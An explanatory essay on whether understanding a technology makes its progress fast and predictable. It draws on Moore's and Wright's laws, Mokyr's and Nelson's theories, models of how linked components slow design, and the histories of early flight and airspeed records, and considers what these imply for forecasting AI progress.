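# Does understanding a technology make its progress fast and predictable? The evidence, and what it implies for AI

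## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Technological forecasting means trying to predict how much better or cheaper a technology will be at a future date. It is hard partly because technologies improve at such different speeds. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares the costs of three sources of electricity. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The cost of electricity from American nuclear plants, which also date from the 1950s, doubled or tripled. The price of coal fluctuated for 150 years with no lasting trend.

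The economist Richard Nelson found the same unevenness across human activity. Computing and parts of medicine have advanced enormously, while schoolteaching may hardly have advanced in a century. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) finds it striking that the fast fields all seem "closely connected to a powerful applied science or engineering discipline".

Observations like his lie behind a common argument that technologies improve quickly and steadily once engineers understand why they work, so artificial intelligence (AI) should too, either now or when somebody works out the theory. The argument conflates how well people understand a technology, how fast it improves and how predictable the improvement is. These can vary separately, so testing the claim depends largely on distinguishing them.

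### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that understanding a technology makes its progress both fast and predictable. The weak form is only that, given the same money, demand and ease of testing, engineers who know why a technique works will improve it faster than engineers who do not.

Nelson's position is closer to the weak form. He thinks strong science makes the search for improvements much more efficient, but he accepts that a technology can advance cumulatively even when the science behind it is weak, provided that people can try variations in use and tell which ones worked. His argument is about speed, so the claim that progress in a well-understood field should also be steady needs separate evidence.

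The difference matters for AI because people can draw two different forecasts from the same premise. One is fast, steady progress. If AI is already a proper engineering field, or is becoming one, a forecaster may feel justified in extending its trend line, as with computer hardware. The other is a sudden jump when a theory arrives. Tomaso Poggio, who directs the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT, described a version of this in the CBMM panel discussion *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020). He said that inventors built telegraphs, generators and motors after Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 without knowing what electricity was, but that "the real progress" began with James Clerk Maxwell's theory some sixty years later. He thought machine learning might follow the same course, and soon.

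In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet, and that discovering it will suddenly produce a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI. He takes the human brain as proof that the core exists. His forecast is about finding a method rather than understanding it, since engineers could find such a core by trial and error and still be unable to explain it.

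The two forecasts rely on different versions of the claim. Anyone who extends a trend because a field is well understood assumes that understanding is *sufficient* for fast and steady progress. Anyone who expects the best progress to wait for a theory assumes that understanding is *necessary* for it, which could be false even if the first assumption were true. The forecasts also disagree about predictability, because if a theory did cause a jump in progress, extrapolations from earlier data would be wrong.

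### What it means to understand a technology

Understanding a technology can mean being able to explain why it works, to predict how well it will perform, or to design a better version on paper before anyone builds it. Aspirin shows that people can have the second ability without the other two. Someone with a headache can predict with fair confidence that a tablet will help, and Nelson points out that doctors could do the same when they had little idea why it worked. Neither could have used that knowledge to design a better painkiller.

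Nelson's other medical example is the use of limes against scurvy. People discovered that sailors fell ill when they lacked certain foods, but could not explain why until the discovery of vitamins. The finding was still precise enough to act on. Explanation can also come before practical use. Brain scientists have learned a good deal about the mechanisms of perception and thought, but Nelson thinks those findings are still many steps away from being useful in day-to-day teaching.

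Designing something on paper does not always require a full theory. An aircraft designer with a wind tunnel can measure how a proposed wing behaves and reject a bad one cheaply, even where theory cannot predict the airflow. Nelson, following the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, adds that inventors nearly always attempt more than they can test in this way, so they must rely partly on actual use to learn whether a design works.

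The claim is worth testing only if "understanding" a technique means knowing why it works. That knowledge rests on what the economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the technique's epistemic base, the body of knowledge about nature that underlies it. If "understanding" instead meant the ability to predict performance, "well-understood technologies are predictable" would be nearly true by definition, and no case history could be evidence for or against it.

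Predicting how one design will perform is also different from predicting how a whole technology will improve over twenty years. Farmer and Lafond made the second kind of prediction for 53 technologies using only their past costs. A forecaster can therefore project a trend without knowing its causes. This leaves open whether projections are more accurate for technologies that people understand.

### Improvement rate and doubling time

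The usual way to put a number on speed is to assume that performance grows by a constant percentage each year:

q = q₀ · exp(kt)

Here q is performance, q₀ is performance at the start, t is time in years, and k is the improvement rate. Performance has doubled when exp(kt) equals 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, or about 0.693/k. If performance doubles every two years, k is 0.693/2, or about 0.35.

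A k of 0.35 means performance rises by roughly 41% a year, not 35%, because growth compounds continuously and each year multiplies performance by exp(0.35). Farmer and Lafond give "about 40%" for the same pace. Even small differences in k add up quickly. A technology that doubles every two years improves 32-fold in a decade, while one with a k of 0.035 improves by only about 40% in that time and takes twenty years to double.

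To calculate k, we first have to decide what q measures, and the choice affects the result. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and that no single number covers them all. They settled for inflation-adjusted unit cost, mainly because it allows comparison between very different products. When q is value for money, k is the rate at which cost falls. The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, so k is roughly 0.1 and the cost halves about every seven years.

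### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. Researchers have since stretched his observation into a hypothesis about technology in general, the generalised Moore's law, on which cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

p = p₀ · exp(−kt)

where p is the cost of one unit and p₀ its starting value. Only time appears on the right-hand side (k is a constant that differs from one technology to another).

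Theodore Wright had proposed a different relation in 1936, from a study of aeroplane costs. Wright's law ties cost to experience:

p = A · x^(−w)

where x is the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made, and A and w are constants. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) has the same law the other way up, with performance proportional to x^w. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so with a w of 0.32 cost falls by a fifth every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's explanation, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts it, was that workers on the shop floor gain experience with the processes and materials and get better tools. That is learning how to make a thing, which need not involve learning why it works.

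The two laws look like rivals, but in most data they are very hard to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative production itself grows exponentially, at a rate g, so that x = x₀ · exp(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

p = A · x₀^(−w) · exp(−wgt)

which is the generalised Moore's law with k = wg. In numbers, if cost falls by a fifth with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, then cost falls by a fifth every two years. Someone looking only at the cost curve could not say whether the calendar or the factory was responsible.

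The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found support for it in data on 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every one, and the two laws forecast costs about equally well, with Wright's slightly ahead. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed that Wright's law can outperform Moore's by much only if the growth of production fluctuates a great deal, which it mostly did not in their data on 51 products and technologies. A long factory shutdown would help separate the laws, because Moore's predicts that costs would keep falling and Wright's predicts that they would stop. Lafond and colleagues also acknowledge, but leave aside, that falling costs may drive production as well as the reverse, since cheaper goods sell in larger numbers.

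Neither formula has a term for understanding, so any effect of understanding must appear in the size of the constants or in how closely real costs follow the curve. Farmer and Lafond's version of Moore's law separates the two. The logarithm of cost falls by k each year on average, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The average fall measures speed, and the typical size of the shocks measures how unpredictable the path is. Speed and predictability need not go together, since a technology with a large k can also have large shocks. Brewing costs, for example, improve slowly but are among those that Nagy and colleagues could forecast with the least error.

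Researchers comparing many technologies often use the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities vary together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compares technological domains, which are sets of artifacts that serve one function using one body of technical knowledge, such as solar cells. It reports an r of 0.76 between a domain's improvement rate and a measure based on the importance and immediacy of its patents. This is a strong correlation, but patents are at best indirect evidence that anybody knows why an invention works.

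### Four combinations, and what would count against the claim

Crossing understanding with speed gives four possibilities. The examples below are first placements, and some of them are open to dispute.

| | Fast improvement | Slow or no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Well understood** | Computer chips | Nuclear power |
| **Poorly understood** | Present-day AI | Schoolteaching |

Chips and schoolteaching fit the claim. Nuclear power seems to conflict with its strong form, because physicists understood the chain reaction before the first commercial plant opened in 1956, and costs still rose. But people can know why fission releases heat without knowing why a power station is expensive to build. Before putting a technology in the top row, one has to ask which part of it people understand and whether that part limits its progress.

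AI appears to count against the claim that understanding a technology makes its progress fast. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) describes the present as the fastest expansion of technological capability in history, but also says that "we don't know why" modern AI works. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, agreed in an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT, and compared AI to steam engines before physicists had worked out the statistical theory of heat. He also said that progress to language models had in a sense been "just a scale game". If so, money and computing power may have produced the fast progress that the claim attributes to understanding.

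The evidence that would count against the claim depends on the version. A few solid cases of well-understood technologies that improved slowly (the top right of the table), or quickly but erratically, would be enough to refute the strong form. Fast progress in technologies that nobody understood would not refute it, because the strong form is only that understanding is enough for fast, predictable progress. Such cases would, however, be evidence against the forecast that AI's best progress must wait for a theory.

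No single case can refute the weak form, because it holds only when other things are equal, and they seldom are. Nelson lists research spending and expected profit among the reasons some fields outpace others. Testing the weak form takes many technologies and a measure of understanding that does not depend on how fast they improved. Otherwise, people may call a field well understood because it did well. An r near zero between this measure and k, among technologies with similar resources, would be evidence against the weak form. A high r would support the weak form but not settle the question, because Nelson suspects that causation runs partly the other way, and that technologies that are easy to experiment on may produce both good science and rapid progress.

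Timing gives a sharper test. If understanding drives improvement, a technology's k should rise some time after the technology is explained. If the curve was already steep and kept the same slope afterwards, that would suggest the explanation made little difference to the pace. If understanding makes progress predictable, forecast errors over the same number of years should be smaller for well-understood technologies than for poorly understood ones.

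## Theories of why some technologies improve faster than others

Economists and engineers have offered two main kinds of explanation for why improvement rates differ. Joel Mokyr and Richard Nelson explain them by what people know about a technique and how easily they can learn more. A group of physicists and engineers explain them by the design of the product, especially how many of its parts have to change together. The difference matters because a field can acquire a good theory without its products becoming any simpler.

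### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two parts. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as how to make steel. Propositional knowledge is knowledge about nature, such as the fact that the properties of steel depend on its carbon content. The propositional knowledge underlying a technique is called its epistemic base, which can be wide or narrow.

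Mokyr (2007) argues in *The European Enlightenment, the Industrial Revolution, and Modern Economic Growth* that people knew very little about why any technique in use before the Industrial Revolution worked. They made iron without metallurgy and dyes without organic chemistry. They still produced important inventions, because trial and error or luck can lead to a device that nobody can explain. But inventions then needed a long series of small refinements, which Mokyr calls microinventions, and people who didn't know why a device worked could make these only slowly and at high cost.

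Someone who knows why a device works can find its faults more easily and adapt it to new uses. They also know what will not work, so they don't try it. As Mokyr noted in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (2005), this kind of knowledge kept inventors from fruitless searches, such as the one for a perpetual motion machine.

Mokyr's example of progress on a narrow base is the fifteenth century, which produced the printing press, the three-masted ship and cast iron. Each settled into a standard design and then improved very little. He thinks the cotton machinery and steam engines of 1750 to 1800 could easily have stalled in the same way. On this account, a technology with a narrow base can improve at a respectable rate for a while, but the rate should then fall towards zero unless the base widens.

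An explanation can take decades to improve a technology. James Neilson's hot blast of 1828, which saved a great deal of fuel in Scottish ironworks, drew on a calculation of how much gases expand when heated, which the French chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had published in 1802. The delay was much longer for steel. Three leading French scientists established its chemistry in a paper of 1786, but Henry Bessemer's process for making it cheaply came seventy years later. The paper had no immediate practical result, and the historian John Harris thought that only people who already knew how to make steel could have understood it. Mokyr nevertheless doubts that the industry could have got far without the discovery. In both cases, a study that looked for a rise in k only soon after the explanation would have missed it.

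Science contributed little directly to the main inventions of 1760 to 1800, which is a difficulty for Mokyr's theory. He answers partly that science mattered more later, when it kept progress going. He also argues that an epistemic base includes, besides theory, catalogues of facts and regularities that people could rely on without being able to explain them. For example, engineers had tables of the power of steam engines from 1718, long before anyone formulated the laws of thermodynamics.

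This broad definition makes for better history, but it makes the claim about understanding harder to test. An engineer can learn from a table of engine performance that something works and how well, but not why. If such tables count as part of the base, almost any technology that improved steadily will have had a wide base. Mokyr's evidence therefore supports the importance of organised knowledge in general more strongly than that of explanation.

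### The feedback loop

Mokyr argues that growth continued after 1800 because knowledge of nature and knowledge of techniques began to reinforce each other. Better knowledge of nature improves techniques, and better techniques give scientists new instruments and new puzzles. Better lenses, for instance, let astronomers build better telescopes and make discoveries that had been out of reach. Each round makes the next one easier, so progress can speed up where it would otherwise have stopped. Mokyr thinks this feedback became much stronger by the early nineteenth century, and that this change did more than anything else to keep the Industrial Revolution from dying out.

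Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products displace old ones. The economic historian Julius Koschnick has since tested the feedback loop statistically.

When a field has both strong science and fast progress, cause and effect are hard to separate because each can drive the other. The science may have caused the progress, or the progress may have funded the science and supplied its instruments. The historians Nathan Rosenberg and Derek Price argued that influence ran mainly from technology to science. Mokyr suggests that a third factor drove both. In the eighteenth century, the belief spread among educated Europeans that people could and should use knowledge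 of nature to improve material life.

### Cheap tests in place of theory

Mokyr's argument is about whole economies over centuries. Nelson asks why some fields in the same rich economy move quickly while others hardly move at all. Part of his answer is that strong science lets inventors see some way beyond current practice and tell which paths are promising and which are probably dead ends. The management scholars Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson have compared science to a map for this reason. He also argues that science provides cheap ways to test ideas "off-line", meaning away from real use. A chemical company can build a small pilot plant before paying for a full-sized one, and engineers in many fields can now try a design on a computer first.

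Off-line testing works only if engineers can take a technology out of its normal surroundings and what they learn in the laboratory still holds when they put it back. They must also be able to describe a successful version precisely enough for other people to copy it. Drugs usually meet these conditions, because a pill is much the same in any hospital, but teaching methods usually do not. Researchers have often reported methods that worked in an experimental school, but teachers elsewhere got different results, partly because nobody could say exactly what the successful teachers had done.

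Because none of these requirements is about theory, Nelson accepts that a technology can keep improving even when the science behind it is weak, as long as people can produce variations on a technique, judge reliably which ones are better and copy those. He considers these abilities more basic than science because he thinks progress always needs them and a strong applied science cannot develop without them. For example, he blames the slow progress against breast cancer as much on doctors' inability to get clear evidence about which treatments worked as on weak underlying science.

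Cheap and reliable testing can therefore partly substitute for theory. A field with no theory, but with tests that take an afternoon, might well improve faster than one with an excellent theory and tests that take ten years. This possibility is a serious problem for the view that fast progress requires understanding.

Theory still helps people decide what to test and in what order, even if the tests themselves stay the same. Nelson's *Bounded Rationality, Cognitive Maps, and Trial and Error Learning* describes a chemist looking for a better element to put into a molecule. If the chemist tries the next heavier element each time, the results will vary wildly. If the chemist moves down a column of the periodic table, where the elements have similar outer electrons, the results may change gradually enough to show which direction is better.

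A theory can do this without being true. Before doctors accepted that germs cause infectious disease, many blamed foul air and so cleaned up cities, which helped to prevent epidemics. To explain why such theories succeed, Nelson describes a walker who finds that paths through woods tend to be good, when the real reason is that many of them pass lakes. The rule works well until the walker reaches a region where the woods have no lakes. Knowing the true cause is most valuable when conditions change, since a rule based on a coincidence may then fail without warning.

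Even when a theory is true, most of the work of applying it may remain. Germ theory alone was not enough to stop cholera or malaria, because health officials also had to learn that cholera spreads through contaminated water and malaria through mosquitoes.

People can sometimes make a technology easier to experiment on. When manufacturers replaced coordinated human work with machines, engineers could vary the machines one at a time and measure what happened, which increased engineering knowledge. Nelson doubts that schools could do much of this, partly because few people would want them to.

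### How linked parts slow a technology down

The rival explanation starts from the fact that an engineer who changes one part of a machine often has to change several others to fit. A more powerful engine, for example, may need a stronger frame, which adds weight and cancels some of the gain. The more parts a change affects, the less likely it is to improve the machine overall.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, which they published in a journal in 2011. A product in their model consists of n components, and its cost is the sum of their costs. Changing any component affects d components, counting itself. Inventors then repeat four steps:

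1. They pick a component at random.
2. They identify all the components that it affects.
3. They draw a new cost at random for each of these.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, they keep the change. Otherwise they reject it.

The simplest case has a single component with a cost between 0 and 1. If its present cost is c, a random new cost will be lower with probability c. When it is lower, it will on average be half of c. The expected fall in cost from one attempt is therefore

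c × c/2 = c²/2

Each success removes the same share of the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the product improves. This rough calculation gives the correct shape for the cost curve, though not its exact height. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t) of the starting cost, so it takes 9 attempts to reach a tenth and 99 to reach a hundredth.

With d linked components, all the new costs together have to beat the old total. If that total is C, and C is no more than 1, the probability of success is

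C^d / d!

where d! is the product of the whole numbers up to d. Since a success still removes a fixed share of the cost on average, the expected fall per attempt is proportional to C^d × C, or C^(d+1). Treating attempts as continuous gives

dC/dt = −B · C^(d+1)

where B is a constant. The solution is that C^(−d) rises by a fixed amount with each attempt. After many attempts, cost is therefore proportional to t^(−1/d), so the number of linked components sets the exponent of the cost curve.

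The following table compares one component with three that all affect one another. Each component costs 0.1 to begin with.

| | One component | Three linked components |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 10 | 1 in 222 |
| Chance once the cost has halved | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,778 |
| Long-run cost after attempts double | 50% of previous cost | 79% of previous cost |
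| Attempts needed for a tenfold fall in cost | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |

This is Wright's law if the number of attempts rises in proportion to cumulative production. Three linked components give an exponent w of one third, so cost falls by about a fifth each time production doubles, a common figure in real industries. The total number of components does not affect the exponent. A product with thousands of parts could improve quickly if each part affected only itself.

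The full model has one more constant, γ (gamma), which measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. The probability of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, and the exponent becomes 1/(γd). The table uses γ = 1. If γ were 2, the exponent would halve, as it would if each component affected twice as many others.

In McNerney and colleagues' model, inventors draw new designs at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, yet the model still produces the cost curves found in industry. Such a curve is therefore not in itself evidence that inventors understand the technology. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a real designer who knows some science and has seen past designs should do better than random search, and that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are. Knowledge can therefore affect the exponent in their model, but they do not say by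 how much, and they have no independent way to measure γ.

### Why some designs improve steadily

In real products, some components affect many others and some affect few. An inventor can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it. The easiest of these routes determines how fast the component improves in the long run. The slowest-improving component determines how fast the whole product improves, because it makes up a growing share of the remaining cost as the others get cheaper.

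The number of such bottlenecks also determines how steady progress is. McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of each of three designs with seven components. In one design, four components were equally slow to improve. Their improvements came at different times and averaged out, so the total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, a single component was much slower to improve than the rest. It rarely improved, but the gain could be very large when it did, so the total cost fell in irregular steps.

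This gives a reason to expect speed and predictability to vary separately. Two designs can improve at the same slow average pace, but progress is steadier in one with many equally difficult parts than in one where a single part is the main obstacle. This result holds whether or not inventors know why any of the parts work. If the model is right, forecasters deciding how far to trust a trend should consider how many components are holding the technology back, as well as how well people understand it.

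Researchers could test the model with a design structure matrix, a grid on which engineers mark which parts of a product affect which others. They could calculate d from the grid and compare it with the product's cost curve. Getting enough grids would be hard, since each requires long interviews with the people who know the product.

### A common pool of ideas

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee, engineers at MIT, extended the model from single products to whole technological domains. They wanted to explain why performance improves exponentially with time, and why some domains improve much faster than others. They attribute the exponential improvement to a pool of ideas that inventors in every domain can use.

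An idea in this sense is a way of using a natural effect. For example, physicists understand that light travelling inside a dense material reflects back from the surface if it strikes at a shallow enough angle. The idea that enters the pool is to use this effect to send light along a glass fibre. Engineers have used the same effect in telecommunications, microscopes and fingerprint readers.

New ideas come from combining old ones. In the simulations, each idea has on average one chance per time step to combine with another, and a quarter of these attempts succeed. Because each attempt uses two ideas, the pool grows by one eighth per step, or an exponential rate of about 0.118. The number of combinations inventors try rises in proportion to the number of ideas, so the percentage growth rate stays constant.

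Growth by combining ideas cannot continue forever on a fixed stock of basic ideas. If no combination can use the same basic idea twice, five basic ideas allow only 31 ideas in total, ten allow 1,023, and twenty allow more than a million. Basnet and Magee put Mokyr's feedback loop in mathematical form by assuming that growing scientific understanding supplies new basic ideas, while the tools that come from combining ideas limit how far understanding can grow.

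In the simulations, more understanding raised the rate of improvement when a shortage of basic ideas was holding inventors back, and made little difference when they still had plenty of combinations to try. When the pool began with five basic ideas and understanding had to grow fivefold before it yielded another, progress kept stopping and starting, and the average rate fell to 0.039. When understanding had to grow by only half, the rate was back at about 0.12. With twenty basic ideas at the start, the rate stayed close to 0.12 however slowly new ones arrived. This result helps reconcile Mokyr's history with fast progress in poorly understood fields, but it is not independent evidence for the loop, because Basnet and Magee built the loop into the model and say they cannot test its details.

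To explain differences between domains, they add two constants:

k = A × K / d

Here K is the growth rate of the common pool, d is the number of linked components from the earlier model, and A is how strongly performance responds to a change in a basic dimension of the design, such as its size.

Blast furnaces and computer chips show why A varies. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area. Doubling its width, length and height therefore gives eight times the capacity for about four times the cost, which is twice the value for money, so A is 1. Computer chips improve as their features shrink. Smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit into the same space, so computing per unit of volume rises with at least the third power of the reduction, and A is 3 or more. Shrinking every feature by 10%, for example, raises computing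 per unit of volume by more than a third.

If K is 0.12, a domain with both A and d equal to 1 doubles its performance in about six years. Raising d to 3 lengthens the doubling time to about seventeen years, while raising only A to 3 shortens it to about two. These figures only illustrate the formula, since nobody has measured K. The fastest domain in Magee's data improves about 22 times as fast as the slowest. Basnet and Magee think that d might reach 6 in practice and that A is 3 to 4 times larger for chips than for engines, so differences in d and A could in principle account for nearly all of that range.

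Physical laws limit how far engineers can reduce d. For this point, Basnet and Magee rely on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle large amounts of power. Power transfers efficiently only when the part sending it matches the electrical or mechanical properties of the part receiving it, so the two have to be designed together. High power also brings heat and other side effects that engineers must control. A chip handles only information, at very low power, so its designers can isolate each part from its neighbours. A jet engine may therefore improve more slowly than a chip even if engineers understand both equally well.

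The formula also implies that technologies that improve faster should have proportionally larger fluctuations, because the same constants scale both the supply of ideas and its random variation. Basnet and Magee note that Farmer and Lafond found roughly this pattern in their cost data. A fast technology would then be harder to forecast over a given number of years than a slow one, which is the opposite of what the strong form of the claim implies.

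### The keyword test

Basnet and Magee could find a design structure matrix for only one domain with a known improvement rate, so they looked for signs of linked components in the wording of patents. Basnet and an intern read 60 patents from five domains and noted words that tended to appear where an inventor described one part of a design causing trouble for another. They chose six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They rejected "problem" because about 40% of its uses were unrelated to such conflicts.

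Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, then took about 100 of the most-cited patents in each domain and counted how often the six words appeared per 100,000 words of text. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest counts, while CT scanners and superconductors had the lowest. If the words measure d, the improvement rate should rise with the inverse of the count.

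The published version, *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017), reports a correlation of 0.56 between the keyword count and improvement rates across 27 domains. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about twice in a thousand trials (p = 0.002). The keyword count accounts for just under a third of the variation in improvement rates (0.56² ≈ 0.31). Basnet and Magee expected only a moderate correlation because the test leaves out A.

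They also repeated the calculation for 20 random selections of 14 domains and got correlations between 0.41 and 0.81. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one or two unusual domains. It does not show whether the method would work on new domains, since every selection came from the same 27. The one clear failure they report was genome sequencing, which they had to exclude because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the word counts meant little.

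A larger doubt is whether the words measure linked components at all. Any inventor explaining why an old product needs replacing would be likely to use "disadvantage" and "overcome". Patents in mature fields such as aircraft may mention known faults more often than patents in newer fields do, and mature fields may improve more slowly for other reasons. Basnet and Magee confirmed by reading patents that the words usually referred to real design conflicts, but they checked only five of the domains. Their result makes it more plausible that design affects the rate of improvement. It does not show that understanding has no effect, because they did not measure how well people understood each technology.

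### Whether more science would raise the rate

On Mokyr's account, discovering why a technology works should eventually speed up its improvement, or at least keep it improving where it would have stalled, if its budget, its design and the available tests stay the same. The gain should be greatest where people had known least. The case of steel suggests that the gain could take a long time to appear.

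On Nelson's account, a discovery should speed up progress if it helps engineers choose which variations to try or judge which results to trust. If it is too far removed from practice, as he thinks brain science is from teaching, it might change nothing for decades. He warns against spending heavily on improving a practice that nobody understands, but he also thinks a useful science may not be possible until the practice becomes easier to experiment on.

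In the model of McNerney and colleagues, the effect of new knowledge depends on what it changes. Suppose attempts at improvement were already growing exponentially, and the knowledge simply let engineers make twice as many each year as they otherwise would have. A product with three linked components would end up about a fifth cheaper than it would have been, and its cost would then go on falling at the old rate. To speed up progress lastingly, the knowledge would have to make better components easier to find, which lowers γ, or let engineers separate parts that used to depend on each other, which lowers d.

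Basnet and Magee's model gives the least reason to expect a field's own science to make it improve faster than other fields. New understanding goes into the common pool and raises K for every domain at once. Benson and Magee compared this effect to a rising sea in their earlier study of patents. A domain with many linked components would improve faster than before, but its rate of improvement would still lag behind the others' by the same ratio. Nelson's account, by contrast, implies that fields with stronger applied science should improve faster than the rest.

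Comparing fast and slow fields will not settle this disagreement, because the two explanations often apply to the same technologies. A component that affects few others is easy to test by itself, and Nelson thinks such testing allows a strong science to develop. Simple designs could therefore produce both good science and fast progress, even if the science added little to the progress. To find out how much the science adds, researchers would have to compare technologies with similar designs and ease of testing but different amounts of science behind them.

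## Case histories of flight, the transistor and the laser

People who argue that understanding a technology makes it advance quickly often cite the aeroplane, the transistor and the laser. Each has a definite date of invention and a record of later performance, so we can check what engineers knew beforehand and whether the rate of improvement rose afterwards.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

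Wilbur and Orville Wright had almost given up on flying by the autumn of 1901. They had designed their second glider to lift its own 100 pounds plus a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself, even when it met the wind at a much steeper angle. The brothers measured only a third of the lift they had calculated.

They had used the standard formula of the time:

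L = s · V² · A · C

Here L is lift, V is the speed of the air, A is the area of the wing, C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and s is Smeaton's coefficient, which relates the speed of air to the pressure it exerts. The Wrights took C from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. For s they used 0.005, a value that the English engineer John Smeaton had worked out for windmills in the eighteenth century and that engineers had trusted for almost 150 years.

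The brothers first suspected that Lilienthal's figures were wrong, and Wilbur said so in a public lecture. To check, they mounted a bicycle wheel horizontally on the front of a bicycle, attached a flat plate and a small curved wing to the wheel, and rode through Dayton as fast as they could. If Lilienthal's figures and Smeaton's were both right, the forces on the two surfaces would balance and the wheel would stay still. The wheel turned because the wing produced less lift than the figures predicted.

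The bicycle test was too crude to show which figure was wrong, so the Wrights built a wind tunnel from a box and a fan, with balances inside to measure lift and drag. They tried up to 200 small steel wings that autumn, then tested the most promising 30 or 40 in detail. By mid-December, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, they had found to their surprise that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and that Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. They put the correct value of the coefficient at about 0.0033.

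That correction explains only part of the shortfall. With s at 0.0033, lift should have been 66% of the original prediction, but the glider had produced 33%, so something else was halving it. One cause was that the Wrights had used Lilienthal's tables without allowing for the different proportions of their wings. The wing curve he recommended was also inefficient.

The Wrights now knew how much lift each shape would give, but not why. Wilhelm Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out the basic mathematics of lift between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of wings of finite span in 1918. The aeroplane therefore came before a good explanation of lift. This history fits Nelson's point about cheap tests, since the brothers had built one full-sized glider a year, and the tunnel let them compare more than a hundred wings in a few months.

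### Propellers and engines

The 1903 aircraft also needed propellers. Shipbuilders had rules of thumb for theirs but no theory that the Wrights could use, so the brothers treated each blade as a small wing moving in a spiral, which let them calculate its thrust from their wind-tunnel data. The Wrights reported that their first propellers turned about 66% of the engine's power into useful work. The propellers were the part of the aircraft that came closest to being designed on paper from theory.

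Lighter engines mattered too. The power an aircraft needs in level flight equals its drag multiplied by its speed, so a better wing reduces the power the engine must supply. Engines had been getting lighter for their power for decades, and the Wrights' mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built a petrol engine that gave about 12 horsepower and weighed less than 200 pounds. That was close to the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, a comparison some writers have used in arguments about AI. If engines had kept improving, somebody could eventually have flown with a worse wing than the Wrights'.

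A powerful engine was not enough by itself, however. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, built an aircraft with an engine of about 52 horsepower. The aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The brothers' knowledge of wings and control probably made the first flight happen sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

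### The airspeed record

The speed record shows how the pace of improvement changed after 1903. The table uses the official records and the same formula for k as before.

| Period | Record at start and end (mph) | k per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 26 to 127 | 0.23 | 3 years |
| 1913–1934 | 127 to 441 | 0.06 | 12 years |
| 1934–1955 | 441 to 822 | 0.03 | 23 years |
| 1955–1965 | 822 to 2,070 | 0.10 | 7 years |
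| 1965–1976 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 0.005 | 135 years |

The speed record grew fastest in percentage terms at the beginning, when engineers knew least about why wings work, and it grew more slowly after Prandtl's theory than before it. Dividing the record at turning points that are obvious only in hindsight exaggerates the contrast between periods. The official list also leaves out secret wartime flights, such as one by a German rocket plane that reached 624 mph in 1941. Even so, the growth rate k changed too much for anyone to have forecast the record from its past trend.

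AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, reports in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* that the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year up to 1955 and 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The faster pace began in 1956, when a British aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record by 310 mph, or about 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. The later average appears to include that jump, and counting from the 1956 record lowers it to about 103 mph a year. AI Impacts took the speeds from an online list that it had not verified.

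Better theory contributed to the rapid growth of the 1950s. Convair's F-102 fighter comes close to a controlled experiment. The first version could not fly faster than sound in level flight. In 1952 Richard Whitcomb, an American government engineer, had found that drag near the speed of sound depends on how smoothly the total cross-section of an aircraft changes from nose to tail. Convair narrowed the body where the wings joined it, and the redesigned F-102 passed the speed of sound in December 1954. It also had a stronger engine, so the new shape does not explain all of the improvement. Jet engines also improved greatly over the decade, and the Cold War gave governments a reason to pay for fast aircraft.

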